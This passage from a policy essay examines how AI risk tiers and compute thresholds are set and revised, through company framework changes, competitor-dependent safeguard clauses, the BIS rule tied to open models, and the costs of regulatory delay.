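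All three states now use the same compute and revenue figures. This simplifies compliance, but it also discourages each state from changing its figures, because the first to do so would give developers a second set of tiers to follow.

### Companies that rewrite their own tiers

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tiers in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had rated models on this category, which covers the ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI said it would instead manage the risk through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a very similar danger, harmful manipulation, to its own framework as grounds for a stricter tier.

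Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had a different complaint about the April revision. He noticed that OpenAI had also dropped a promise to test some fine-tuned versions of its models and left this out of its published list of changes.

Anthropic has moved its tiers in both directions. In March 2025 it introduced new thresholds that made its policy more detailed. That May it made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, just before the company had to meet the standard for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, drew attention to the timing. Insiders with wide access are hard to defend against, and Anthropic may have been right that the standard was too demanding. But because the company made the change so late, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was a sensible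 correction or was made for convenience.

The February 2026 version went furthest. It dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause training, regardless of what others did, if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could force a halt. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worried that under the new one danger might rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

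Companies need some freedom to revise the documents that define their AI tiers. They wrote the first ones before anyone had much experience testing for dangerous capabilities, and some early thresholds were too vague to test. However, a government that revises a control list doesn't usually pay the cost of complying with the stricter tier.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not let the state reject a change, and the public may learn of one only after it has taken effect. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must send the Commission's AI Office any update to their frameworks within five business days.

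### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards in response to what another company has done. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

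Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, which applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it lowered its own safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said only that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

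Safeguards on one model sometimes prevent little harm because people can get the same dangerous help from another, which is the argument for these clauses. But if every company may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective slows this but doesn't prevent it, because each company could still relax to slightly above the level of the last one. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have a similar problem when one of them approves a sale that another refused, and their rule also relies on disclosure to discourage it.

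A competitor's release also does not make a model any less dangerous. Under a clause of this kind, a company changes its safeguards because one more model adds less harm, even though the total danger may be greater than when the company wrote its threshold.

### A threshold tied to the best open model

In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted similar reasoning in its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which would have controlled exports of the weights of advanced AI models as well as chips. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners could have used an exception for most destinations if they met security conditions.

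The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model, as measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The threshold at any time was therefore the larger of two numbers:

threshold = max(10²⁶, *C*)

Here *C* is the training compute needed to match the best open model. If the best open model performed as well as a closed model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, closed models trained with between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a licence. If someone later published an open model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold would rise again without anyone having to amend the list.

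BIS reasoned that an adversary would not need to steal a closed model if it could download a better one. The exemption would also have spared BIS a problem it had with computer exports in the 1990s, when officials kept raising a limit that ordinary machines had already passed. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the 10²⁶ figure by amendment as well.

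The threshold could only rise from its starting point. If better methods had made models trained with 10²⁵ operations as dangerous as those the rule was written for, the rule would not have covered them until BIS amended the list. The best open model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have loosened an American export control by publishing its model's weights. This would have been sound if the rule's only purpose was to protect what was still secret, but the control would have stopped applying to a level of ability just as that ability became available to everyone.

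It would also have been hard to look up. *C* is an estimate of what it would take to match a model, and the estimate depends on whose training methods it assumes. BIS planned to publish guidance and let exporters classify their own models or ask for a ruling, with technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. This difficulty would not have mattered at first, because BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

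The method was never tested in practice. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect in May 2025, and that Washington now has no legal tool for controlling model weights.

### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would have crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and between 45 and 148 would have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that the American states now use.

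The research group Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, and had counted about two new ones a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast range. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would cross the threshold within months. This suggests that the pace has risen, which would put the total well inside the range. These counts are rough because outsiders have to estimate the training compute of many models.

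Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough that a regulator with a small staff could examine each one closely. But the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, so it would stop covering new models at a level of compute it used to cover, even if they were as dangerous as the earlier ones.

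### How far AI advances during a delay

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of software tasks that AI models complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled person. They found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over a delay of *m* months.

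| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic period for objecting to an EU delegated act | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
| Waiting period after a new CWC or drug-precursor listing | 180 days | 1.6 | 3-fold |
| The EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act | 8 months | 2.2 | Almost 5-fold |
| California, from yearly advice to an ordinary new law | 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
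| The joint proposal to amend the CWC schedules, 2018–2020 | 600 days | 5.5 | About 45-fold |

The last figure assumes the current rate will hold for 600 days, which it may not. METR's record over a similar period shows a smaller rise, from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. The comparison is inexact because METR has moved to harder tasks.

These numbers measure capability, not risk. A model that can do a software task 45 times as long isn't 45 times as dangerous, and progress in programming is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The harm from a delay also depends on what other rules apply in the meantime. For example, the general purpose criterion applied to the Salisbury nerve agent before it was listed.

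If officials are slow to raise a compute threshold, some developers have to do safety work and paperwork they could have skipped. But a delay in lowering one may let developers release models that the law was meant to cover without having any extra duties.

How far a threshold would need to fall is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A year later, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations on the lowest estimate, or about 1.7 × 10²³ on the highest. Over 600 days, the compute needed would fall about 6-fold on the lowest estimate and more than 800-fold on the highest. Legislators could write automatic yearly cuts into a law, but with a range this wide they would have little idea how large to make them.

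The expert resets that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would need a large safety margin because capability tests are imprecise. The proposal doesn't specify which tests to use. According to Barnett, rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if methods kept improving until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Speed and legitimacy

The Diffusion Rule shows what can happen when one agency can change a tier alone. BIS issued it a week before a change of president, without first asking for public comment. The next administration rescinded it four months later, and Congress did not vote on either decision. Gibson Dunn had advised clients to start planning for the new licences because it expected the new administration to keep enough of the rule to make planning worthwhile. Any company that followed the advice spent money preparing for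 controls on model weights that never applied.

Officials who can tighten a tier quickly can also loosen it, and so can their successors. This has been true of company frameworks and of the US export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. A quick procedure may still be worth having for dangers that appear suddenly, but its results depend on who holds the power and the pressure they face. Companies that sell AI models have a strong interest in the outcome.

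A government can move even faster by leaving the definition open. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release and chose not to publish it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Officials can apply the term to each new model without amending the framework. However, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats similar models alike, and would not know if it narrowed the term's meaning.

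Slower procedures give others a chance to find mistakes, such as the group of chemicals that Russia eventually dropped from its CWC proposal. The EU's delegated acts are a reasonable compromise because the Commission can act within months, but the European Parliament or the Council can block it. Slow procedures also make it harder to change any tier, whether lax or strict, and those who benefit from the existing tier can use every stage to delay a change.

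Much of a delay can come before anyone starts the formal steps, as it did with the Salisbury nerve agent and the amphetamine precursor BMK glycidic acid. The Commission has been able to change its compute threshold since August 2024, long enough for the basic three-month objection period to have run nine times.
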